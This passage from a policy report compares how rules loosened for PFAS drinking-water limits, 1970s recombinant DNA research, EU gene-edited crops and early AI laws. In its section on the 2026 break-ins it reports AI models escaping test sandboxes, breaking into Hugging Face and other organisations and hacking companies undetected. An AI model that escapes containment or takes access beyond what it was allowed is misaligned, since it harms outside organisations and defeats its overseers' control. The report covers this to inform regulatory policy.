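The savings would also be small. The EPA estimated the yearly cost of the 2024 limits at $1.549 billion, of which the PFHxS limit accounted for $11.6 million, or less than 1%. Most systems with too much PFHxS also have too much PFOA or PFOS, and would need to treat their water anyway. A rougher estimate, covering all the limits the EPA would withdraw, puts the saving at about $82 million a year. The agency valued the lost benefits at $6.7 million a year, but that figure counts only the extra PFOA and PFOS that treatment for PFHxS would have removed, and leaves out the benefits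 of avoiding the other chemicals.

The EPA first tried to get the limits cancelled in court, where water utilities and chemical companies had challenged the 2024 rule. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* gives the timeline. In September 2025 the agency asked the judges to cancel the limits on the four PFAS without a full hearing. They refused in January 2026, saying the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action". The EPA then asked them to separate and suspend that part of the case while it wrote a new rule, and they refused again in March. The judges heard oral arguments on 18 September.

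The main utility associations say the rule has legal flaws, but they have asked the court to send it back to the EPA without cancelling it, according to WaterWorld's *Water sector weighs in on legal challenge to EPA PFAS rule* (2026). They argue that cancelling it would disrupt the work utilities are already doing to comply. This is an early stage of path dependence, since suddenly removing the rule would now inconvenience some of its challengers.

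Neither proposal was final by 21 November 2026, according to *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026), and both appear to have remained proposals in early December. The court does not appear to have ruled either, so the 2024 limits and their 2029 deadline still apply. If the judges uphold the way the EPA adopted the limits, the agency will lose the only reason it has given for withdrawing them. If they find the procedure unlawful and strike down the limits, they may never need to decide whether an agency can avoid the anti-backsliding clause by admitting a mistake.

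## Genetic engineering: the laboratory rules of 1976

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued strict rules on genetic engineering to guard against dangers that nobody had yet observed. That makes the rules the closest precedent for early rules on frontier AI. The drinking-water law forbids the EPA from weakening its limits, but the NIH was free to loosen its rules, and within about five years it had exempted most of the experiments they covered.

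### A moratorium without a law

Recombinant DNA is a technique, first reported in 1972, for moving genes from one species to another. A scientist takes a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, out of a bacterium, cuts it open with an enzyme, splices in a piece of DNA from a frog or a virus, and puts the ring back. The bacterium then copies the foreign DNA every time it divides. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut, so people worried that a modified strain might escape and spread.

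The first objection to genetic engineering came before the technique was ready. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. The microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned to protest, and Berg postponed that part of the work. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), researchers at a conference in June 1973 learned how easily a new enzyme let them join DNA from different sources, and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The academy put Berg in charge.

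In July 1974, Berg's committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. The committee could not enforce this moratorium. It also asked the NIH to write guidelines and called an international meeting to decide what to do next.

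About 150 scientists, some 90 of them American, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. In a show of hands, they overwhelmingly agreed that work should resume with safeguards, but they argued until the last hour about which ones. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 request, and Joshua Lederberg, who feared the recommendations would become legislation. The day after the conference ended, an NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

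### Laboratories and bacteria in grades

The NIH issued its own guidelines in June 1976. They combined physical containment, which keeps microbes inside the laboratory, with biological containment, which uses microbes too weak to survive outside it. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, had championed biological containment at Asilomar. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the grades of containment.

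| Grade | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | A steady inward flow of air through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through glove ports |
| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12, a harmless laboratory strain |
| EK2 | K-12 weakened so that no more than one cell in 100 million should keep the foreign DNA alive outside the laboratory |
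| EK3 | An EK2 strain whose weakness further tests had confirmed |

The guidelines banned some experiments and set a minimum level of containment for each of the others. Scientists could sometimes use weaker containment of one kind if they used stronger containment of the other. For most random pieces of primate DNA, for example, they could use either a P3 laboratory with an EK3 strain or a P4 laboratory with an EK2 strain.

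The guidelines applied only to researchers with NIH funding, though other federal agencies soon adopted them and most companies complied voluntarily. A scientist who broke them risked losing grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients with recombinant DNA without permission, and the NIH cut his funding.

### What the tests found

Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, thought the guidelines needed revision within six months. He wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that molecular biologists had drafted them without enough help from experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. In June 1977, such experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. Two British scientists had already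 presented data at Asilomar suggesting that K-12 rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two NIH virologists, designed a more direct test of whether bacteria could carry a tumour virus into an animal. They chose polyoma, which infects mice so readily that a tiny dose leaves antibodies in the blood, so the test had a good chance of detecting an infection if one occurred. Their team put the virus's entire DNA into weakened K-12, gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and then looked for antibodies.

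The team had to work in a P4 laboratory, and in May 1977 an opponent sued to stop the study. A federal court refused to block it in March 1978. The team published its first results a year later. They showed that, in this case, putting viral genes into a bacterium had made them much less dangerous. Mice that received live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected. Some injected DNA that contained two linked copies did infect mice, but far less readily than the virus itself.

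The result was reassuring about one virus in one weak strain, but it did not show whether a modified bacterium might make a harmful toxin or hormone in the gut. Critics also objected to how scientists had chosen the tests. According to an article in the environmental magazine Grist, the historian Susan Wright found the transcript of a planning meeting where one participant said, "It's molecular politics, not molecular biology", and others wanted an experiment that would look good in the press. Wright also says that some test animals developed tumours and that no major journal published those results. The claim about publication is too strong, because Rowe and Martin's team reported its tumour tests on hamsters in *Science* in September 1979. The complaint about the choice of strain is fairer, although most laboratories did use K-12.

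### From strict rules to exemptions

The NIH relaxed the guidelines in several steps, which Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, sets out in detail.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, and exemption for the least hazardous |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for much work with K-12, and notice to a local committee instead of the NIH for many projects |
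| November 1980 | Lower containment for other hosts, and simpler notification |
| July 1981 | Exemption for work with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | A simpler set of rules, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding |

About 80% of studies used K-12, so the 1981 exemption covered most of the field. That year David Baltimore, who had helped write the 1974 request, and Allan Campbell proposed going further and making the guidelines voluntary. But in February 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them compulsory.

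The first relaxation came two and a half years after the guidelines and 18 months after Falmouth. By comparison, the FDA took about five years to relax clozapine testing after the first large study. The Falmouth consensus contributed more to the 1978 revision than the polyoma experiment did, because the polyoma results had not yet been published. The experiment, further NIH studies and practical experience supported later relaxations. According to Talbot, scientists had made millions of recombinant DNA clones by 1983 without any demonstrated harm.

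The rules loosened mainly in response to evidence. Most of the loosening began under Carter, though the 1981 and 1982 changes also suited the Reagan administration's wish to deregulate. Many of the scientists who judged the risk had an interest in the outcome because they wanted to do the research. But infection experts had less to gain, and thousands of laboratories would have had trouble hiding an outbreak.

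### Why it still took two and a half years

As NIH director, Fredrickson could issue guidelines without a public hearing, whereas a regulation would have required a formal procedure and a statute an act of Congress. He avoided regulatory agencies' procedures partly so that the NIH could respond to new information. But the 1976 guidelines stayed "practically frozen", in his words, until the end of 1978 because the NIH had not said how it would change them.

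Opponents of the research therefore fought over procedure, using a federal law that requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions. The health secretary's staff also examined each draft. The July 1978 proposal and its supporting documents filled 136 pages, drew 170 responses and led to another public hearing. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the first scientists to call for caution, was complaining that the advisory committee had begun to resemble a "ponderous" regulator.

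The 1978 revision fixed the problem by creating a regular procedure. Anyone could propose a change, and the NIH would publish it at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in public. The committee then voted, and the NIH director made the final decision until June 1981, when the head of one of the NIH's institutes took over that role. The NIH then amended the guidelines about every three months. The revision also gave the committee more members from outside science, which made it harder to accuse researchers of loosening the rules in private.

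LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who later served on the committee, also blames the missing procedure more than the strictness of the rules. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, he estimates that Asilomar and the committee together set the research back by two or three years at most. For work with K-12, the rules look like a regulatory false positive, so the delay was a real loss. But *T*, the time the mistake lasted, was short. The people it held back were also organised, understood the evidence, and had seats on the committee that could correct it.

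### Congress held back and cities did not

In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA. Their proposals included licensing laboratories, punishing violations and halting the research until someone had assessed the risks. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and legislators lost interest as the fears faded. None of the bills reached the floor of either chamber. A narrower bill in 1980, which would have made companies report their work, also failed. If Congress had passed a detailed law in 1977, the NIH could have exempted K-12 only if that law allowed it or Congress voted again.

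Local governments moved faster. In the summer of 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused the more hazardous experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, warned that "something could crawl out of the laboratory", according to Time's *Doomsday*. The city appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. The board heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. The city council agreed in February 1977.

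These local rules persisted as the federal ones faded away. By 2024, some ninety communities in the Boston area had adopted their own (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). Biotechnology companies often welcomed them because a town with settled rules was less likely to turn against a new laboratory and frighten its investors. In 1982 a technician at Biogen in Cambridge poured five gallons of modified bacteria down a sink, and the company's president had to answer questions from city officials. Despite the rules, the area developed the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

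### The questions Asilomar left out

Berg chose who came to Asilomar, and nearly all the invited participants were molecular biologists. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely alone. The conference did not formally discuss the letter. The group's *Dealing With Experts* later argued that researchers stood to gain publications, promotions and business contacts from the work they were judging, while most other people faced different risks and benefits. The objection is reasonable, but independent members alone would not necessarily have produced stricter rules, since Cambridge's lay board reached almost the same conclusion as the NIH.

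The narrow agenda was a more serious weakness. The organisers asked how to contain experiments, but not whether anyone should alter human genes, who would own the results, or how an army might use them. Some of these questions later came before the NIH committee. In June 1982 it declined to ban the use of recombinant DNA for biological weapons, reasoning that an existing treaty already covered such use. It took up human gene therapy in the mid-1980s and added rules in that area after it had relaxed those for laboratory work.

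Other critics thought the guidelines too weak for an irreversible danger. The *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* records a warning from the biologist Robert Sinsheimer that ending production could stop the pesticide DDT but not escaped organisms. The ethicist Daniel Callahan argued that scientists had a duty to do no harm but no duty to do this research, so the government should lean towards caution. Later experience makes the NIH's choice look safe, but it doesn't refute Callahan's argument, because officials in 1976 could not have known how things would turn out.

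### Europe's law on modified crops

Europe was not unusually strict about laboratories. In 1976 European scientific bodies compared the NIH guidelines with a British system, and a leading committee of biologists left each country free to choose, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. European governments then relaxed their laboratory rules at roughly the same time as the Americans, although they treated crops very differently.

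A European Union law adopted in 2001 requires companies to get a risk assessment and official approval before they sell or grow a genetically modified organism (GMO). In 2010 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, reviewed more than 130 research projects and concluded that GMOs were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred plants, but the law stayed in place. It exempted older methods that cause mutations with radiation or chemicals, and in July 2018 the EU's highest court refused to extend that exemption to newer, more precise methods. Breeders therefore had to follow the GMO rules if they made a single chosen change to a plant's DNA, but not if they used radiation to cause random mutations.

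The EU finally eased the law on 17 June 2026. The new regulation covers two methods: targeted mutagenesis, which changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, and cisgenesis, which adds genes from other plants that the plant could crossbreed with. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains the two categories.

- Category 1 plants have a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. They escape most GMO requirements, though seed bags must carry a label and organic farmers may not use them.
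- Category 2 plants have larger or more complex changes. They still need a risk assessment, approval and full labelling, and countries may ban their cultivation.

Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, point out that the reform also offers no route for edited farm animals or microorganisms. Opponents think the reform goes too far, and EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) reports their complaint that Parliament failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

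As of December 2026, the looser rules are law but do not yet apply. The European Commission says the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and officials must still write detailed rules for verifying category 1 plants. Until July 2028, every plant made by the new methods remains under the 2001 law. That law will by then have governed them for 27 years, ten of them after the court's ruling. The regulation does not loosen the rules for crops made with genes from unrelated species.

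The EU moved to loosen its rules partly because its food safety agency had found in 2020 that targeted mutagenesis posed no new hazards compared with conventional breeding, and partly because the Commission wanted European agriculture to be more competitive. The comparison with the NIH is limited because crops grow outdoors and can cross with other plants, while the laboratory rules were meant to keep microbes indoors. Still, much of the difference in speed came from who had to agree. The NIH needed a committee vote and an official's signature, while the EU needed the approval of its Parliament and a large majority of its national governments. European shoppers also saw little benefit from modified crops, so few of them asked for change.

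### What AI shares with genetic engineering

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference on AI at Asilomar, and people who propose a pause on AI have looked to the 1974 moratorium as a precedent. In both fields, some researchers warned of disasters that had not happened. *Trust in Science*, an article about gene editing, describes how the biologists of the 1970s had to study a technique's dangers without running the risks that had led them to stop. AI developers face the same difficulty, because they cannot fully test what a more capable model would do without building one. Sinsheimer's worry about escape also applies to AI, since nobody can recall every copy of a model once its developer has published it.

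*Scientific slop* (2026), an article on AI-generated text in genetics research, argues that Asilomar dealt with laboratory containment but ignored wider institutions, and that current AI governance repeats this error by relying on disclosure, journal policies and voluntary guidelines. It also says that competition led governments to abandon most of the restrictions within a decade. Competition may have hastened the change, but this account omits Falmouth and the experiments, which gave the NIH good reasons to relax the rules.

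The biggest difference is who pays for the research. Walters thinks the NIH guidelines worked partly because the federal government paid for most of the research, so scientists who ignored them could lose their grants. Private companies pay for most frontier AI, so a threat to withdraw grants would hardly affect them. Berg warned of this problem in biology, writing in *Nature* in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late" for the Asilomar approach.

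AI also has no equivalent of K-12. Most genetic engineers used this same well-known bacterium for years, so each study of its safety helped justify relaxing the rules for thousands of other experiments. AI companies replace their best models within months, and a test showing that one model is safe is much weaker evidence that a more capable successor is safe.

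## Artificial intelligence: the first laws and their early revisions

The main Western rules on AI date from 2023 or later, so there are only about three years of evidence on them. In that time, governments in Europe and the United States have postponed, replaced or revoked several of them. Most of the loosening concerned everyday uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. The rules on frontier models have mostly stayed in place, and since the summer of 2026 officials have been preparing to tighten some of them.

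### The AI Act and its postponement

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices and sets separate duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Its longest list of duties concerns "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants, marks exams or assesses borrowers, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, its maker must assess the risks, check the quality of the data, document how the system works and make human oversight possible.

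The Act's duties start in stages. The bans began in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models in August 2025, and most of the high-risk duties were to follow on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to postpone those high-risk duties. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the resulting law as the first substantive change to the Act. Negotiators agreed on a text on 7 May 2026, the European Parliament approved it on 16 June, and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted it on 29 June. According to the law firm Cooley, the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

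| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| A supervised test scheme for AI firms in every member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

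For some products, the effects will last well beyond the new dates. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system already on the market by December 2027 has to meet the high-risk duties only if its maker substantially modifies it afterwards. A hiring system launched in November 2027 could stay on sale for years without meeting them, while an identical system launched by a rival two months later would have to comply. This is another case of the "new source bias" that Crandall described. Software changes often, so many older systems will probably lose the exemption, but their makers will have a reason to avoid major improvements.

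### Late standards and industry pressure

The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The bodies were due to finish in 2025 but missed the deadline. Without the standards, a company would have had to work out for itself what the Act means by, for instance, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a regulator might later have disagreed.

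That was a real problem, and it justified some delay. The Commission had originally proposed that the duties start a few months after it confirmed that standards and guidance were available, and no later than the dates now in the law. Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but the duties will not start until December 2027 even if the standards are ready sooner.

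In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, also called for a two-year pause. The Commission said there would be no pause, but proposed one four months later. Cooley notes that member states had also raised serious concerns about the pace.

The amendment was also part of a wider campaign to simplify EU law. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, lists ten packages, on subjects from farming to chemicals, that the Commission has put forward since February 2025, after EU leaders called for simpler laws. Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot deputy minister who spoke for the Council, said the AI deal would strengthen Europe's "digital sovereignty and overall competitiveness", according to CoinGeek's *EU lawmakers agree provisional deal on simplified AI rules*. Neither the call for simpler laws nor the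 benefits Raouna cited concerned how dangerous high-risk systems are.

Campaigners objected that the delay would leave people unprotected. Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI, reports that 127 civil society groups and trade unions urged the Commission to halt its plans. It also reports a warning from Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, that a person refused a loan by a biased model might never learn of the bias and would have no recourse. The claim about recourse is too strong, because EU data-protection law already lets people contest some fully automated decisions. But few people will contest a decision if they can't see that it was biased, and the Act will not require the system's maker to look for bias in advance until its high-risk duties apply in December 2027.

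### What the amendment kept and what it tightened

Apart from the delay, industry got less relief than expected, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* on the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch. A company that decides its own system is exempt from the high-risk rules must still enter it in a public register, although the Commission had wanted to drop that requirement. Legislators also rejected a proposal to make it easier to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when testing for bias.

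Some of the smaller changes did loosen the Act:

- AI that only assists users or improves a product's performance no longer counts as a "safety component", unless its failure would endanger someone.
- Most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, which a separate machinery law covers.
- Companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets can use simpler paperwork.
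- Companies no longer have to "ensure" that their staff understand AI. Governments must instead help them to improve that understanding.

The same law added bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and on systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including nudifier apps. A provider breaks a ban if it designs a system to produce such material, or if the system foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. The Commission's November 2025 proposal included neither ban. Soon afterwards, people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of children and celebrities, and legislators added the bans within about six months. This is the quick tightening after an alarm that Hanson described, although the same law also included a postponement.

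The amendment did not change the duties on general-purpose models. Their makers must document how they trained a model and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, as planned. The amendment also strengthened the Commission's AI Office by giving it sole charge of supervising most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and clearer powers to carry out inspections.

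### The American reporting duty

The United States had a binding federal rule on frontier AI for less than 15 months. In October 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Companies also had to report how they protected the model from theft and what their safety tests had found. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would require quarterly reports, but it did not finish it.

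Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised this in their platform the previous summer, arguing that the order held back innovation. The government had barely begun to collect reports, and nobody had published an assessment of whether they were useful. The revocation was therefore political, and it was quick because a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature.

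Part of the idea behind the 2023 duty returned in a weaker form. An order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The 2023 duty had required only reports, not access to the models. But companies can refuse the new request, and officials have no power to approve or block a release (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The White House finished a framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August but had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

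### California's veto and its narrower law

California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to The Verge Today's *California AI safety bill 1047 vetoed Gavin Newsom*, the bill mainly required a "kill switch" for shutting a model down, plans for testing it for catastrophic risks, and protection for employees who reported violations. The state's attorney general could have sued companies over safety incidents.

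Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, after fierce opposition from startups, large technology companies and several Democratic members of Congress. He had warned that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to Magzter's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures*. He also argued that regulation should rest on "empirical evidence and science". R Street Institute's *California's AI contradiction* criticises him for dropping that standard in a later order on AI. Because SB 1047 never became law, the veto does not count as loosening an existing rule.

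Newsom then asked a group of researchers for advice. He signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. SB 53 does not require a kill switch or outside audits. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, found that legislators had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

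One purpose of SB 53 is to produce the evidence that Newsom thought SB 1047 lacked. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the dilemma behind it. Acting too soon may entrench a policy that does not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, companies design their own precautions, since they know the technology best, but must disclose them so that officials can check them. The weakness is that the state still depends largely on what companies choose to measure. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

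### The Colorado law that never applied

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 required anyone who developed or used AI for important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Users also had to assess a system's effects and tell people when it had contributed to a decision against them. Governor Jared Polis signed the law but publicly voiced misgivings and urged legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

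In August 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed the start of the state's AI Act to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI sued to block the law, and the state suspended enforcement. On 14 May legislators repealed and replaced it (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). The new law, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (*A view from DC*, 2026) describes the new law as narrower than the original, which Colorado "never implemented".

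Colorado's revised law is narrower and starts later, so it counts as loosening in the sense used here, even if it proves to be a better law. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) argues that legislators moved their attention from the technology to its effects on people. Companies will still have duties such as meaningful human review of decisions.

At an October hearing on the detailed rules, business groups from technology, banking and other industries continued to press for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted the duties to begin at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general's office kept the January date but said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the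 Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on the Chamber's behalf that this promise was not binding and that the office had published no estimate of compliance costs. The second objection is fair, but the lack of an estimate also means that the companies asking for relief had no official figures to support them.

### Federal attempts to override the states

A federal law could loosen all of these state rules at once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. At the start of July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In *A Moving Target*, written the next day, Leicht warned that the fight had been closer than the vote suggested.

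Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has opposed each federal attempt since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

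In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft AI bill. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. SB 53 requires no such audits, so the draft could have tightened the rules for those four companies while taking away states' power to go further.

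House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, unions and consumer advocates opposed it, and a safety group said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Congress does not seem to have passed this or any other general override by early December 2026. SB 53 therefore remains in force, and Colorado's replacement law is still due to take effect in January.

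### After the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, during tests of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped an environment designed to keep them off the internet. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, through a previously unknown flaw. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Further disclosures followed, and California's government later counted dozens of incidents in which models had escaped tests and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

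California responded first. On 18 September Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It told state agencies to advise him within two months on four changes to the law:

- placing independent inspectors inside the laboratories of large frontier developers
- having outsiders verify companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments
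- requiring a kill switch for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- widening the list of incidents that companies must report

The last item addresses a gap that the break-ins had exposed. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a hack usually causes neither. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the kill switch came from the bill that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, and describes the order as a response to growing public alarm. Newsom is also a likely candidate for president in 2028. But the incidents were also real evidence that a model could break out of its developer's control and attack others, a danger that had been largely hypothetical in 2024.

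*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the agencies' recommendations, which went further than the order. The state would set minimum safety standards itself, require outside testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help. The legislature would still have to pass these measures, and Newsom has suggested a special session.

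One new California law passed in September, SB 813, which creates a system for certifying independent organisations that assess AI for safety risks, according to Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. Its sponsor introduced the bill in 2025, before the break-ins, so they cannot have prompted it, though they may have helped it pass. The state has until May 2027 to publish the certification criteria.

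In Europe, the incidents led to the first use of the new powers over general-purpose models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office asked the two companies for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies as of 6 December. It could open formal cases that month or in January. A company that broke the rules could face a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

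Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the models escaped during tests. But it also requires makers of the most capable models to address serious risks that arise from development as well as from use. If the exemption applies, EU law will have a gap much like California's, and closing it would take another amendment.

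The federal government added no binding rules. It completed its framework for voluntary tests of AI models' hacking abilities a few weeks after the first break-ins (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but Trump had ordered that work before the break-ins happened. According to Kuang, Trump dismissed calls from within the industry for slower development as a "conspiracy".

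### Has evidence relaxed any AI rule?

No AI rule examined here has loosened because new data showed that the risk was smaller than rule makers had believed. The table lists the main cases.

| Rule | From adoption to loosening | Had the duty begun? | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting duty for very large models | 15 months | Yes | It held back innovation |
| Colorado's 2024 Act | 15 months to the first delay, 24 to replacement | No | It was too hard to comply with |
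| EU duties on high-risk systems | About 2 years | No | Technical standards were late |
| EU duty to ensure that staff understand AI | About 2 years | Yes | Simpler rules for companies |

Two of the four rules had never applied, so nobody could have learned from experience whether they prevented harm or what they cost. A late standard is evidence that companies will struggle to comply on time, which is a reason to delay a rule, but it does not make a biased hiring system less harmful. The EU's narrower definition of a safety component comes closest to correcting a false positive. Legislators recognised that a feature which only makes a machine more convenient does not necessarily endanger anyone if it fails, but they concluded this by reasoning about the definition rather than by studying accidents.

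Leicht offers a different kind of evidence, that early rules can target the wrong thing. The AI Act's drafters first wrote it around particular uses of AI, then hurriedly added rules for general-purpose models based partly on the computing power used in training. Developers soon began to improve models by letting them compute for longer while answering, which a training threshold does not measure. Leicht thought SB 1047's thresholds would have been hard to apply to the best models of 2025. This is a good reason to revise thresholds, but it does not show that the rules were too strict, since an outdated threshold can also miss a dangerous model. The 2026 amendment did not change the EU's training threshold.

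It is not surprising that new evidence has not yet led legislators to loosen these laws. The NIH took two and a half years to relax its rules on genetic engineering, using a far simpler procedure than a legislature's, and SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months. The most important new evidence about frontier models so far is the break-ins, which point towards stricter rules. They have no bearing on whether Colorado or the EU was too cautious about software that screens job applicants. Finding that out would require comparing employers who follow such rules with employers who do not, which will first be possible in Colorado after January 2027.

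## What separates the rules that loosened from those that did not

Governments have loosened several AI rules without waiting for new evidence about the risk, which is unusual compared with how they loosened older rules. The table counts a rule as loosened only if the change had become law or agency policy by early December 2026. "Mixed" means evidence and politics both played a large part.

| Rule and year | Loosened? | Time to first loosening | Who produced the evidence | Who pushed | Legal form | Evidence-led? |
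|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore well control (2016) | Yes | 3 years | The regulator, disputed | The president | Regulation | No |
| Reactor hydrogen recombiners | Yes | 24 years from Three Mile Island | Government-sponsored researchers | Plant owners | Regulation | Yes |
| ALARA for radiation (1971) | Proposed | 55 years so far | Studies of workers, mostly supporting the rule | The president | Regulation | Mostly not |
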